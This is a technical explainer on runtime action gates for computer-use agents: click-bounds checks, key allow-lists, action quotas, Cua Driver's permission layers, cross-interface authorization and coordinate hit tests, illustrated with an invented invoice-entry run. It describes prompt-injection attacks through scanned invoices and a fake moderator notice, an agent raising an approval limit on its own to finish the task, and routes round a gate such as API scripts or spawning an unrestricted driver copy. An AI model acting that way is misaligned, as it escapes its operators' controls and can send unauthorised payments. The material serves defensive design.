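# Runtime action gates for computer-use agents: click bounds, blocked key chords and action quotas

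## What an action gate checks

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software by reading the screen and issuing clicks, keystrokes and scrolls. It reads the screen either as a screenshot or as an interface tree (the structured list of windows, buttons and fields that operating systems keep for screen readers). An action gate is code outside the model that inspects each input before it reaches the operating system and allows or blocks it. The rules are usually short, such as requiring clicks to fall inside a given rectangle, blocking certain key combinations, or limiting the number of actions in one run.

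Rules like these are easy to write, and they apply no matter what text the model has just processed. But they are blunt, because the gate checks an input, such as a click at a certain point, while the user cares about its effect, such as a payment sent or a file deleted.

### The agent's loop

The model has no direct connection to the computer. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for running its Claude models this way, sets out a loop that the developer's own application drives, and Google's *Computer use* and OpenAI's *Computer use* describe nearly the same one:

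1. The application sends the model the user's task and a screenshot.
2. The model returns a final answer or one or more proposed actions, such as a left click at (512, 742).
3. The application carries out the actions on the machine, in order.
4. The application captures the screen again and sends the new screenshot to the model, which picks its next actions.

The cycle repeats until the model stops proposing actions or the application reaches a limit. A proposed action is one the model has requested but the application has not yet carried out. The gate runs between steps 2 and 3, inside the capability layer, the software that offers the agent its actions and passes them to the operating system.

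Current tools let the model return several actions at once, for example a click, some typing and a request for a screenshot. The model chooses the whole batch from one view of the screen, so it decides what to type before it sees what the click did. If developers want a person to confirm consequential actions, Anthropic advises them to make that check before each action in the batch, because a batch can complete a multistep operation in a single turn. A gate also needs to check each action, because a check that runs once per model response, or reads only the first action, misses the rest.

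Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CUA*, split the model's part of the loop into two stages. Given the user's instruction $U$, the history $H_t$ and the current observation $o_t$, the agent first decides what to do, and then works out where on the screen to do it:

$$a_t = \text{Generate}(U, H_t, o_t), \qquad \ell_t = \text{Ground}(a_t, o_t)$$

In their example, the user wants a customer review copied into a product's Description field. The first stage produces $a_t$, "type this text into the Description field". The second stage, grounding, turns that into $\ell_t$, a click at some point inside the field followed by the text. The split is conceptual, since one model may do both in a single call. A gate normally receives only $\ell_t$, which contains the click's coordinates and the text to type but not the name of the field.

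### What reaches the gate

Computer-use agents choose from a small set of actions. OpenAI's built-in tool has nine action types and Anthropic's has 17, several of which only read the screen. Google's browser version adds a few navigation commands, such as opening a given web address. Six kinds of action account for most of what an agent does. The arguments shown here are Anthropic's.

| Action | What the gate receives | What the arguments leave open |
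|---|---|---|
| Click | A point, such as (512, 742), and any modifier keys held down | Which control lies at that point |
| Drag | A start point and an end point | What moves, and what it lands on |
| Scroll | A direction, an amount and sometimes a point | What comes into view |
| Key | A key or combination, such as ctrl+s, and a repeat count from 1 to 100 | Which program receives it |
| Type | A string of text | Which field has the keyboard focus |
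| Wait | A number of seconds, up to 300 | What changes on the screen meanwhile |

Some proposed actions don't contain all the information a gate needs. In Anthropic's toolset, a click can omit its coordinates, in which case it lands wherever the cursor already is, so a gate that checks positions has to track where the last action left the cursor. The separate actions for pressing and releasing the mouse button take no arguments. One proposed action can also become several inputs. Google's "type" action has an optional flag that presses Enter afterwards, and the sample code for carrying it out deletes everything in the field before typing. A gate that checks only the text would miss the deletion and possibly a form submission.

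A gate can get the name of the front window from the operating system, and can often get the name and type of the control at a given point from the interface tree. Google's recent models also attach an "intent" to each action, a short phrase such as "Click the search box to type the destination." The intent helps people who read the log or approve actions, but it is weaker evidence than the window and control data because it comes from the model the gate is checking.

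### An example: forty invoices

The following case is invented. A small company has an agent enter 40 supplier invoices into a desktop accounting program and submit them for payment. The invoices sit as scanned documents in the program's own inbox pane, and each one takes 12 actions:

- a click on the next invoice, and a click on "New bill", which puts the cursor in the supplier field;
- four pieces of typing (supplier, invoice number, amount, due date) with three presses of Tab between them;
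- clicks on "Save", "Submit for payment" and "Confirm".

The whole run therefore takes 480 actions, excluding screenshots: 200 clicks, 160 typed strings and 120 presses of Tab. The screen measures 3456×2234 pixels. The standard-tier resizing rule in Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* reduces this to about 1372×887 for the model, and the application multiplies each coordinate the model returns by about 2.5 before it clicks.

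### Verdicts and basic checks

For each proposed action, the gate can allow it, refuse it, hold it while a person decides, or stop the run. Google's service also attaches its own similar verdict to some actions, from inside the provider's system. After a refusal, the loop continues. Under Anthropic's conventions, the application reports a failed action as an error with a short description and skips the rest of the batch, and the model plans again. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the checker sends the agent its reasons for rejecting an action and lets it propose another, up to a retry limit. Refusal with a retry suits ordinary mistakes. Stopping the run suits cases where another attempt would be risky, or where a refusal suggests that the agent has lost track of the task altogether.

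The bounds check, the simplest of the three basic checks, tests whether a click's coordinates lie inside a permitted rectangle. For a rectangle with its top left corner at $(L, T)$ and its bottom right at $(R, B)$, the click passes if $L \le x < R$ and $T \le y < B$. Anthropic publishes a sample function that does this for a whole 1024×768 display. It checks only left clicks that include a coordinate and approves everything else, including drags and right clicks, so it is only a starting point. In the invoice run, the rectangle could be the accounting program's window. A click on the desktop outside the window would then fail, but a mistaken click on "Submit for payment" instead of "Save" would pass.

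Keys need a different test, because a key press has no position. The gate compares each key or key chord (keys pressed together to give one command, such as Ctrl+W to close a window) with a list. This can be a deny-list, which blocks only the keys it names, or an allow-list, which permits only the keys it names. If whoever wrote the list forgot a shortcut, a deny-list lets it through even if it is dangerous, and an allow-list blocks it even if it is harmless. The invoice task needs exactly one key outside typed text, Tab, so an allow-list containing only Tab would be enough for the whole run. Lists can cover kinds of action as well as keys. OpenAI recommends keeping an allow-list of domains and actions and blocking everything else. Anthropic and Google both let developers withhold individual actions from the model, which for the invoices could include dragging and right-clicking.

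Neither of those checks tracks earlier actions, so an agent stuck in a loop can keep pressing a permitted button inside the permitted rectangle. An action quota prevents this by limiting how many actions, or actions of one kind, the agent may take in one run. The providers' sample code includes a rough version, with Anthropic's loop stopping after 10 iterations by default and Google's after 5 turns. But those limits count exchanges with the model, and one exchange can include several actions, so they don't firmly cap the number of clicks. For the invoice run, a natural starting quota is 480 actions, with a separate limit of 40 clicks on "Confirm", the action that matters most.

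### Why a short action list gives wide power

An agent with half a dozen kinds of action is in one respect harder to contain than one with hundreds of specialised tools. Suppose an accounting program gave the agent a command for paying a supplier. A gate could read the supplier and the amount from the command's arguments and refuse any payment above a set limit. When the agent works through the screen, the payment is a click at (1180, 742), the same kind of action that opens a help page.

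Liu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visual Confused Deputy* that the effective tool for these agents is the entire screen, and that a command such as click(450, 320) has no meaning without the screenshot. The same click may be harmless or privileged depending on the control underneath. The agent has a fixed set of actions, but they can have as many effects as there are controls it can bring into view, and clicking can reveal new ones. OpenAI tells developers to assume that computer use can reach the same sites, forms and workflows a person can, and to treat that as a security boundary.

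Knowing which control lies under the click helps a good deal, but it isn't always enough to tell whether the click is safe. Liu and colleagues tested a checker that uses the image around the click and the model's stated reasoning. On 13 reconstructed scenarios, it blocked all seven harmful clicks. It also blocked two of the six safe ones, a legitimate "Send" and a move to the trash that the user had asked for. Liu and colleagues call those two errors irreducible at the level of the click, since the button looks the same in safe and harmful uses. Thirteen scenarios is a tiny sample, but this reason doesn't depend on the sample size. In a correct run, the agent clicks "Confirm" in the accounting program 40 times, and a fraudulent 41st click would land on the same button in the same place.

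### Where bad actions come from

Ning and colleagues offer a usable standard for a good action. It serves the user's instruction and no one else's, has no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and can reasonably count as a contribution to the task, even if it is clumsy or fails. Applying that standard requires the instruction, the history and the current screen as well as the action. A simple gate receives only the action and perhaps the name of a window, so its rules only partly match the standard. How well they match depends on what went wrong before the action reached the gate. Even when the user's request is legitimate, there are four possibilities.

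In a **grounding mistake**, the model chooses the right action but clicks the wrong spot. For example, a click intended for "Save" lands on "Submit for payment" next to it. Anthropic lists wrong coordinates among the known limitations of its tool and names very small targets and detail lost in downscaling as common causes. Both apply to a large screen shrunk by a factor of 2.5. Because nobody chooses where these clicks land, some will fall outside any sensible bounds, and a bounds check will catch those.

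**A poor decision** is an error in which the click lands where the model intended but the intention was wrong. For example, the agent enters an invoice twice or takes the amount from the subtotal line. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a test of Operator, an early browser agent, before OpenAI added safeguards. On 100 prompts resembling everyday tasks, the model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to undo. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. The model is long out of date, so its error rate is a poor guide to that of current models. OpenAI also didn't separate misdirected clicks from bad judgement, so some of the 13 may be grounding errors. The same kinds of harm are still relevant because sending an email or setting a reminder requires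 only ordinary, permitted input.

**Prompt injection** is text or images in the content an agent reads that make it follow someone other than its user. A scanned invoice might include a line saying that the supplier's bank details have changed and the record needs updating before payment. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes follows commands in on-screen content even when they conflict with the user's instructions. Choudhary and colleagues show that hostile content can act on either stage of the agent's work. In their product-page example, an instruction inside the review leads the agent to choose the Title field, while a misleading advertisement doesn't change the agent's choice but draws the click to the wrong place. Injected actions are deliberate, unlike random slips. Choudhary and colleagues assume an attacker who may know the defences and adapt to them, and an attacker who knows about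 a bounds check will ask for clicks inside the bounds.

An agent may work towards a harmful outcome that its user did not ask for, even when no one is attacking it and its clicks land where it intends. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) distinguishes this from a general mistake, in which the agent understands the user's intent but slips in carrying it out. The standard example of a general mistake is a grounding error. The harmful behaviour is instead coordinated and goal-directed, and it emerges from a harmless instruction and a harmless screen. In the invoice run, the agent might find that one bill exceeds the program's approval limit, raise the limit in the settings, and continue.

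It is hard to say how often each of these happens in real use. In the benchmark that Ning and colleagues assembled, 562 of 1,000 bad steps followed malicious instructions, 210 did unintended harm and 228 were merely irrelevant to the task. Those proportions reflect how the team built the set, since they kept attacked runs only where the attack had succeeded and planted many of the unprompted deviations themselves. For a gate's designer, the most important difference may be how the agent responds to a refusal. After a misclick, a model will probably try the intended button again, but a model trying to raise the approval limit can use the same error message to look for a route the rules don't cover.

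## Placing the gate and limiting which programs it covers

A gate can block only the actions that pass through it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out the principle of complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. A reference monitor, an idea from the early 1970s, is a checkpoint that examines every request, can't be altered by the programs it controls, and is small enough for people to verify.

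The check should sit at the last point that all actions share, usually the function that sends clicks and keys to the operating system, so that it catches every request. A check inside the left-click code would miss drags if someone later added a separate handler for them. With Anthropic's tool, the developer's own application runs every call, so the developer can choose where the check goes. Saltzer and Schroeder extend the requirement to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, so the gate must also work after the driver crashes and restarts halfway through a run. They are also sceptical of remembered results, so a gate that confirmed the accounting program was in front at the first action must check again at the ninth.

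Saltzer and Schroeder describe a hardware register that limits a program to one range of memory, much as a bounds check limits clicks to one rectangle. The processor lets only a trusted supervisor program load the register, because otherwise the program could change its own limits. An action gate needs the same protection for its policy file, its process and its launch settings. This is harder with a computer-use agent than with an ordinary program, because an agent that can reach a text editor could rewrite the policy by clicking and typing. The file should therefore belong to an operating-system account that the agent can't use.

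Ordinary use doesn't reveal a gate's flaws because nobody tries forbidden actions during normal work, so a failure to block one can go unnoticed for years. Saltzer and Schroeder conclude that someone has to inspect the code line by line, which is realistic only if the gate is small. A designer can keep the final decision in a short function with fixed rules and put anything complicated, such as a model that interprets screenshots, in a separate check. That check can refuse more actions but can't allow one the function has refused.

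### Cua Driver's layers, modes and manifest

Cua Driver is an open-source capability layer for macOS, Windows and Linux. Its developer, Cua, places it between the program that runs the model's loop and the operating system's input functions. Software can call it from the command line, through a programming library, through a background service, or over MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools). All four routes pass the same authorisation check. Cua's *Set permissions*, in its October 2026 version, lists seven layers in that check:

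1. Fixed rules, such as a check on attempts to make the driver act on itself.
2. A built-in map of tools and their risks.
3. The administrator's policy file.
4. The user's policy file.
5. The permission mode.
6. The capability manifest, if the operator has supplied one.
7. A grant made at launch, or a decision by the host application, for the few operations that still need one.

A call goes through only if every layer that applies permits it. For a proposed action $a$ and layers $L_1$ to $L_7$:

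$$\text{allow}(a) = L_1(a) \land L_2(a) \land \dots \land L_7(a)$$

Adding a layer can therefore only shrink the set of permitted actions. If the administrator's file leaves out the tool that runs shell commands, a user can't restore it by listing it in their own file. A reviewer can also read the administrator's file alone and know the most that any agent on that machine can do through the driver.

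The driver's default permission mode, standard, allows clicking, typing, scrolling and dragging in any window without asking. It mainly restricts less common operations, such as attaching to a browser profile that is already logged in or ending a process that the driver didn't start. Bounded mode requires a manifest and denies everything outside it. Unrestricted mode bypasses Cua's approval checks, and Cua intends it for disposable or fully trusted machines. A single command-line flag with "dangerously" in its name turns on unrestricted mode, and requesting the mode by name without that flag fails.

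A capability manifest lists the tools an agent may use and the programs, folders or websites it may use them on. For the invoice run it might look like this, leaving out the expiry times that bounded mode also requires:

```
version: 3
allow:
  tools: [start_session, end_session, get_window_state,
          click, type_text, press_key]
resources:
  apps:
    - bundle_id: com.example.Accounting
      windows: all
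  desktop:
    display: false
```

The last line switches off input by screen coordinates, so each click must specify a window and a position within it. The driver can then identify the target program and reject the click if that program isn't in the manifest. A misplaced click can no longer land in the browser or on the desktop, but it can still hit the wrong button inside the accounting program, as it can with a bounds check.

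Cua's driver won't start if a manifest lists permitted websites and also allows the general click and typing tools, because those tools act on whatever tab is open. Cua recommends running two copies of the driver instead, one for the browser and one for desktop programs, but warns that a copy in standard mode with no manifest can type into any window, including the browser that the other copy is supposed to guard.

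The launcher fixes the mode, the manifest and any grants at start-up. No tool call can change them, and even the operator has to restart the driver to do so, so hostile text on the screen can't cause the driver to loosen its rules. But this protects only that one process. Hermes Agent, an agent product built on Cua Driver, has a "yolo" setting that skips approvals. According to the product's documentation, Nous Research's *Computer Use*, turning it on starts a separate, unrestricted copy of the driver for that session, even if the configuration asks for bounded mode. A person chooses that setting, but an agent with a shell might be able to start its own copy in the same way. Cua states that it doesn't protect against other code running under the same user account or code inside the driver's own process. Defending against either takes a separate account or a separate machine.

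### When the policy file is missing or wrong

Failing closed means refusing actions when the gate, its policy file or its data is missing or broken. In the July 2026 version of Cua's *Permission policies*, if the operator mistyped the path to the policy file, the driver logged a warning, started anyway and allowed every call. Only a file that existed but was unreadable stopped it from starting. By October, Cua had changed the driver to fail closed when the file is missing too, so it no longer starts in that case.

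Saltzer and Schroeder prefer it because a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause refusals, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in one that only excludes things tends to let them through, which normal use may never reveal. With the July driver, a mistyped path would have let all 480 actions in the invoice run succeed, and the only sign of the missing gate would have been one line in a log. With the October driver, the same mistake would stop the agent from entering any invoices, and somebody would look for the cause that morning.

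A policy can also fail open because a rule never runs. Cua's July documentation included a full 33-line sample policy that limited the scroll amount to between −20 and 20. But the sample also listed scrolling among the tools allowed with any arguments, and the driver reads that list first, so the limit had no effect. The October sample leaves scrolling out of that list, so the limit works. An operator's policy can contain the same mistake, and the only sure way to find it is to send an action that the rule should refuse.

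In the October design, the driver stops if someone requests bounded mode without supplying a manifest, but it still starts in standard mode, the default, if the launcher loses all of its settings at once. To guard against this, the script that starts the agent can run the driver's status command, which shows a hash (a short fingerprint) of each loaded policy, and stop if the hash differs from the expected one. During a run, the application's loop should treat a gate crash or timeout as a refusal.

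### Limits by program

A manifest either includes a program or excludes it. Anthropic uses finer limits in its desktop app and in Claude Code, its command-line coding agent. Anthropic's *Desktop application* describes three levels of control. The level depends on the kind of program, and users can't change it.

| Level | Programs | What Claude can do | What the level removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| View only | Browsers, trading platforms | See the program in screenshots | All input |
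| Click only | Terminals, code editors | Click and scroll | Typing, keyboard shortcuts and, it appears, dragging |
| Full control | Everything else | Click, type, drag and use shortcuts | Nothing |

The levels are partly meant to steer Claude towards better tools. Claude has separate tools for browser work and for shell commands, which can run in a sandbox (an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network). If it can't type into a terminal window, it has to use the shell tool, where other code can read the whole command before it runs.

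Each level leaves some risk. Claude can't click in a view-only browser, but it still reads the page, which can carry a prompt injection. In a click-only code editor, Claude can't type a command, but clicking the "Run" button would presumably still execute whatever is in the open file. Full control covers more than ordinary office programs. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* confirms the same three levels and adds that Finder (the Mac's file manager) and System Settings trigger a warning when Claude asks for access but aren't blocked. The accounting program in the invoice run would also get full control, so the levels would keep the agent out of other programs but wouldn't limit what it pays.

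Anyone relying on these levels should check the documentation for the exact product. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, the help page for its general office agent, describes trading and cryptocurrency apps as blocked by default, which is stricter than view only. The page also gives an example of how a limit by program can fail when a click in a permitted program takes effect in another. If Claude clicks a link in an email program that the user has approved, the link may open in Chrome, which the user hasn't approved. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening. For some links, opening the page is enough to cause harm, for instance when the link itself confirms a change.

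### Routes that avoid the screen

Many agents can act without using the mouse or keyboard. Anthropic's products use the screen only after trying dedicated connections to services, the shell and the browser. So even a perfect gate on mouse and keyboard input may cover only the method the agent tries last. If the accounting program also accepts payments through an API (an interface for other software), an agent that can't click "Submit for payment" might write a short script that sends the same payment. It could do this without malicious intent, because models often try another tool when one returns an error.

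Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, propose a way to cover all these routes together. The operator starts from the effects that matter, such as deleting a document or granting access, and works backwards to every route that can cause them: screen, command line, API, script or MCP. The result is a map of paths, each leading from an entry point to the place where the effect becomes permanent. For each registered route $r$, with entry $u_r$ and final point $d_r$, every path $\pi$ between them has to cross a set of checkpoints $C$:

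$$\forall r,\ \forall \pi : u_r \leadsto d_r, \quad V(\pi) \cap C \neq \varnothing$$

Here $V(\pi)$ is the set of points along the path $\pi$. The condition expresses complete mediation, and an operator can test it with a program that deletes the checkpoints from the map and looks for any entry that still connects to its effect.

Once the map passes, each action goes through two stages. In the prepare stage, the system translates the action into a standard record of its effect, with ten fields that include the operation, resource, recipient and quantity. It checks the record against the user's permissions and the run's history, reads the current state of the target, and issues a single-use ticket. In the commit stage, it translates the action again and compares everything with the ticket. If a supplier's record has changed since the prepare stage, for example, the commit fails. The agent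 can't use a ticket from the screen on the command line, because the two routes may fill in missing details differently. If it tries, the system cancels the ticket and the agent has to prepare again. The system reports success only if it receives a matching receipt from the place where the effect happened. If the receipt never arrives, it reports the outcome as indeterminate, since a payment, for example, may have gone through and a retry could send it twice.

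Zhu and Wang tested a reference version with 12 kinds of effect and five interfaces, which gives 60 routes. They ran 1,732 scenarios through each of two software arrangements and recorded 3,464 traces. These contained 960 commits, 2,312 denials and 192 commits that followed a fresh preparation after a change of route, all as specified in advance. The system rejected all 24 deliberately damaged maps and all 720 damaged translation cases, and it gave the specified result in 168 tests that changed permissions, state or tickets at the last moment.

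The most useful comparison for a gate's designer came from removing parts of the protocol. A guard on only one interface gave the right result in 576 of the 1,732 scenarios, while a single policy shared by all the interfaces got 1,440 right. The shared policy missed 292: 96 changes of route, 96 changes of state between check and commit, and 100 cases in which a permitted read of confidential material led to a permitted message to an outsider. Zhu and Wang chose the mix of scenarios, so these results don't estimate real attack rates. But the reason for the gap between the two totals applies generally, because a guard on the screen can't check a request sent by another route.

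All of these tests compare the system with its own specification. No model took part, and the screen actions arrived as labelled form submissions rather than as clicks at coordinates. The hard part of gating raw clicks is working out that a click at (1180, 742) means "pay this supplier this amount", and the protocol is designed as if this were already solved. Zhu and Wang have kept their code and traces private, so outsiders can't repeat the tests.

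Zhu and Wang list nine assumptions behind their formal guarantees. The most demanding is that the map matches the real system exactly, so the guarantees don't cover a route that nobody registered. Every action must be translated faithfully, and labels on confidential data must survive each move between interfaces. The component that carries out an effect must check the state, use up the ticket and record the effect in one indivisible step, and must issue receipts that the agent can't forge. A small company can't add that to an accounting program it bought off the shelf. Shell access is a particular problem because a free-form command can do almost anything. Zhu and Wang advise operators to replace it with a fixed set of typed operations or to leave it outside the protected system.

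Working backwards from the effect is useful even without the protocol. For the invoice run, the operator would list every way to make a payment: the accounting program's window, its file-import folder, its API and the bank's website. The agent needs only the window. The simplest way to block the other routes is to give the agent no shell, API key, bank login or write access to the import folder.

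### Barriers in the operating system

Operating systems also limit which programs can send input to which windows, and these limits still apply if the gate has a bug. On Windows, User Interface Privilege Isolation (UIPI) restricts input by integrity level, which is medium for ordinary programs and high for administrator programs. Microsoft's *User Account Control* explains that lower-privilege programs can't send messages to higher-privilege ones. Microsoft's *SendInput function (winuser.h)* says that a program using this function to inject mouse and keyboard input can target only programs at an equal or lower level. An agent running as an ordinary program therefore can't click in an administrator program's window, even if its gate allows the click.

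An agent can't easily detect the block. Microsoft warns that neither the function's return value nor its error code identifies UIPI as the cause. According to Nous Research, when Hermes works with an administrator window, the screenshot looks normal, but the list of controls comes back empty and clicks return success without doing anything. An agent in this position may keep clicking until it reaches its quota.

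The barrier is also weaker for keys than for the mouse. Nous Research reports that some keyboard events get through, so an agent can still navigate an administrator dialog with Tab and Enter. Microsoft doesn't mention this exception in its rule, so operators should test for it on their own version of Windows. If the exception exists, it affects the invoice run, where the agent needs only the Tab key. Tab can only move between buttons, but Enter could approve the dialog. It would be safer for the gate to refuse all keys whenever an administrator window is in front.

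Microsoft also notes that UIPI has no effect between programs at the same level. The accounting program, the browser and the email program normally all run at the medium level, so Windows doesn't stop an agent from moving among them. The barrier also disappears if the operator runs the agent as administrator, as Nous Research suggests for people who need to control administrator windows. Accessibility tools can request a status called UIAccess that exempts them from the barrier, and a driver shouldn't have that status without a good reason.

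On a Mac, the operator can use system permissions to stop the agent from bypassing the gate. A program needs the Accessibility permission to click or type in other programs, and with Cua Driver this permission belongs to the driver's own app rather than to the terminal that started it. If the operator grants it only to the driver, a script written by the agent can't produce clicks directly and has to send requests through the driver, which checks them like any others. The script can still change files and call APIs, so an agent with a shell needs limits on the shell as well.

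## Checking a click before it lands

A click reaches the gate as a pair of numbers that refer to a screenshot, and the model may have seen that screenshot several seconds earlier. The gate has to work out which point on the real screen the numbers mean and what lies there now. The checks run in this order:

```
check_click(action, seen):          # seen: the screenshot the model used
    x, y = action.x, action.y
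    require x and y are finite numbers
    require 0 <= x < seen.width and 0 <= y < seen.height

    d  = seen.display               # where that display sits, and its size
    sx = d.left + round(x * d.width  / seen.width)
    sy = d.top  + round(y * d.height / seen.height)
    require (sx, sy) inside permitted_rectangle

    target = hit_test(sx, sy)       # the window and control there now
    require permitted(target, action)

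    require screen_matches(seen)
    require hit_test(sx, sy) == target
    dispatch(sx, sy, action.button, action.modifiers)
```

The gate refuses the click if any `require` line fails. It does the arithmetic first because that takes little compute and the result can't go out of date. It checks the live screen last so that the screen has less time to change before the click.

The way a developer writes a bounds check determines whether it catches NaN ("not a number"), the special value software uses for the result of an impossible calculation. Every ordering comparison with NaN is false, so a rule that refuses a click when $x < L$ or $x \ge R$ lets NaN through, while a rule that allows a click only when $L \le x < R$ refuses it.

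If a click has no coordinates, the gate should read the cursor's actual position and check it, starting with the rectangle test. *Pre-Action Grounding Guard*, the documentation for a check in the Python automation library AutoControl, describes a function that rejects points outside the screen but always passes an action without coordinates.

The `permitted` test also needs the modifier keys, because they change what a click does. OpenAI's examples are Ctrl+click, which opens a link in a new tab, and Shift+click, which extends a selection.

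### Converting the coordinates

The screen in the invoice run is the size that Anthropic gives for a 16-inch MacBook Pro. Each pixel in the model's 1372×887 image stands for about 2.52 pixels on the 3456×2234 screen in each direction. Suppose the accounting program's window is the permitted rectangle and runs from (400, 200) to (3000, 2000). The model proposes a click at (1300, 800), and the conversion gives:

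$$s_x = 1300 \times \frac{3456}{1372} \approx 3275, \qquad s_y = 800 \times \frac{2234}{887} \approx 2015$$

This point is to the right of the window and below it, so the gate refuses the click.

If the developer forgot the conversion, the gate would test (1300, 800) unconverted, find it inside the rectangle and pass it. The click would land on whatever the model saw at about (516, 318), in a different part of the screen. A bounds check gives little protection against this mistake. On this screen, about 55% of the points in the model's image would pass without conversion, and almost all of those clicks would land in the wrong place.

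Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) lists clicks that are consistently off in one direction as the symptom of mismatched sizes. Here the clicks would land too far up and to the left, and the error would grow with distance from the top left corner. A developer can check for this before a run by having the model click a few marked targets in a test window. The gate must also check the same point that it dispatches, because if later code converts the coordinates, the operating system receives a point that the gate never checked.

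Macs often use different units for screenshots and clicks, and a screenshot can have twice the resolution of the click coordinates. If that applies here, the click coordinates run only to 1728×1117, the right factor is about 1.26, and the same window runs from (200, 100) to (1500, 1000). The check still works if the rectangle and the click are in the same unit.

Anthropic's service also shrinks any image that exceeds its size limits, without notifying the application. The limits depend on the model, so changing models can break a conversion that used to work. It is safer for the application to resize each screenshot itself and store the exact size with it, like `seen.width` and `seen.height` in the procedure above.

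Even a correct conversion can't restore detail that the smaller image lost. Anthropic's example is a 16-pixel checkbox on a 3840×2160 screen, which shrinks to about 5 pixels in a 1280×720 image. If the model is three pixels off centre in that image, it misses the checkbox.

### Finding out what lies under the point

A hit test finds the window and control at a given point. Operating systems provide functions for this, and in a browser a script can find the page element there. The test can turn (1180, 742) into "button 'Submit for payment', accounting program", so the gate's rules can refer to controls by name. In the invoice run, the gate could allow "Save" and hold "Confirm" until a person approves it.

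The gate should calculate the permitted rectangle from the window's current position. If someone drags the accounting window 300 pixels to the right, a stored rectangle would still permit clicks on the strip that the window has uncovered, which might now show an email program.

Choudhary and colleagues use a hit test in Secure-CUA, their browser agent, which hides untrusted page content from the model that picks the click. The model's coordinates refer to a 1280×720 image. The software requires a finite pair, converts it to the browser's own coordinates, rounds it and rejects points outside the visible page. It then finds the live element at that point and refuses the action in any of these cases:

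- there is no element there;
- the element belongs to an embedded frame that the rules don't allow;
- the click would lead away from the application's own site;
- the element lies in an untrusted part of the page that offers no permitted interaction.

Typing requires an editable text field, and a key press requires a control that can take keyboard focus. Before a key press, Secure-CUA moves the focus to the control it has just checked, so the key doesn't go to a previously active field.

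A click can land on a working, permitted control and still be wrong. Choudhary and colleagues attacked an earlier agent, CaMeL-CUA, which writes a fixed program for the task and uses a vision model to locate controls. The program included a step to click the upvote button on one forum post. A fake moderator notice on the page led the vision model to return the coordinates of the downvote button on a different post, and the agent clicked it in four of five runs. A gate that compared the name of the requested control with the name of the control at those coordinates would probably have caught the mismatch.

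The same comparison helps catch ordinary mistakes. If the model's stated intent is to click "Save" and the hit test returns "Submit for payment", the gate should refuse the click. A mismatch strongly suggests an error, though a match is only weak evidence that the click is correct. Liu and colleagues argue that a check has to work outside the agent's own perception, as a hit test does.

Anthropic designed Claude Code to leave the user's terminal window out of screenshots while keeping it visible on screen, so a model could pick a point that the terminal covers. A hit test on the live screen would detect the terminal.

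Hit tests don't work in every program. Some programs draw their whole window as a single picture, and for a remote desktop the test may return only the name of the remote-desktop program. Nous Research warns that the interface tree is wrong on some surfaces and tells its agent to compare it with the screenshot. When the gate can't identify the control, it can compare images instead, or refuse the click if mistakes in that program have serious consequences.

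### Drags, scrolls, displays and batches

The gate needs to run the full procedure on both ends of a drag, because the start point determines what moves and the end point determines where it goes. Dragging an invoice to the "Paid" folder is a different action from dragging it to the bin. If the permitted area is one rectangle and the drag is a straight line, testing the two ends also covers the path, because a straight line between two points in a rectangle stays inside it. If the drag bends, or the area has a protected panel in the middle, the gate also has to test each segment of the path. OpenAI suggests putting this kind of check in a small helper function that runs before every drag.

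An agent can also build a drag from separate actions that press the mouse button, move the cursor and release the button. If the gate only refuses the release, the button stays down. The gate could instead move the cursor back to where the drag started and release the button there, which usually leaves the item where it was.

In some programs, turning the mouse wheel over a number field or drop-down list changes its value, so a scroll needs a hit test at its point, just as a click does. Earlier coordinates are also out of date after a scroll, so the model needs a new screenshot before its next click in that area.

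**Several displays.** Each display has its own size and position, and a display to the left of the main one usually has negative x-coordinates. If that display is 1920×1080, starts at (−1920, 0) and is shown to the model at 1280×720, the model's point (640, 360) converts to (−960, 540). Refusing negative numbers after the conversion would block every click on that display, so the procedure tests for them before converting. AutoControl's bounds function takes only a width and a height, so it appears to suit a single display. The gate should also test the point against each display separately, because a rectangle drawn around displays of different heights includes empty corners that belong to no display.

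**Batches.** The gate runs the procedure for each action in a batch just before dispatching it. After the first action, the screen usually no longer matches the model's screenshot. In the invoice run, a click on "New bill" opens an empty form, so a strict comparison would block the typing that follows. The gate can instead take a new reference image after each action and use the hit test to confirm that the next control is the expected one. This is weaker than the full check because the model never received the new image.

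For consequential clicks, the gate should end the batch and require a new screenshot. If clicking "Submit for payment" opens a dialog with a "Confirm" button, a model that puts both clicks in one batch has to choose where to click "Confirm" before any screenshot shows the dialog.

### Clicks by element number

Some capability layers list the controls on the screen and let the model click one by its number. In Nous Research's example for its Hermes agent, entry 7 is a link called "Sign In", and the model clicks it by asking for element 7. The proposed action contains no coordinates, so a bounds check has nothing to test. A guard that passes every action without coordinates would pass all these clicks.

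The gate should look up the element number and apply its rules to the control's window, type, name and position. This is in some ways easier than checking a point, because the name is already known and there is no scaling to get wrong. Hermes also accepts element numbers for drags and scrolls, and those need the same lookup.

If a click by number seems to have done nothing, Hermes's instructions can send the agent back to clicking by coordinates, so the gate needs the same rules for both. If it checked button names only for clicks by number, it would block a click on "Submit for payment" but allow a second attempt at the button's coordinates.

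### Snapping to the nearest control

A click that lands a few pixels outside a button usually does nothing. AutoControl's guard can correct such near misses by snapping, which moves the click to the centre of the nearest known control within a set distance. Its documentation gives the example of a five-pixel miss.

Suppose an email program has two small buttons side by side. "Archive" runs from x = 385 to 415, and "Delete" runs from 425 to 455. The model's target is "Archive", but its click lands at x = 421, in the gap between them.

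| Button | Distance from 421 to its edge | Distance from 421 to its centre |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 6 | 21 |
| Delete | 4 | 19 |

"Delete" is closer by either measure, so the guard moves the click to the middle of "Delete" and turns a miss that would have had no effect into a deleted message. With the scaling from the invoice run, the gap between the buttons is only four pixels wide in the model's image, so an error of this size is quite plausible.

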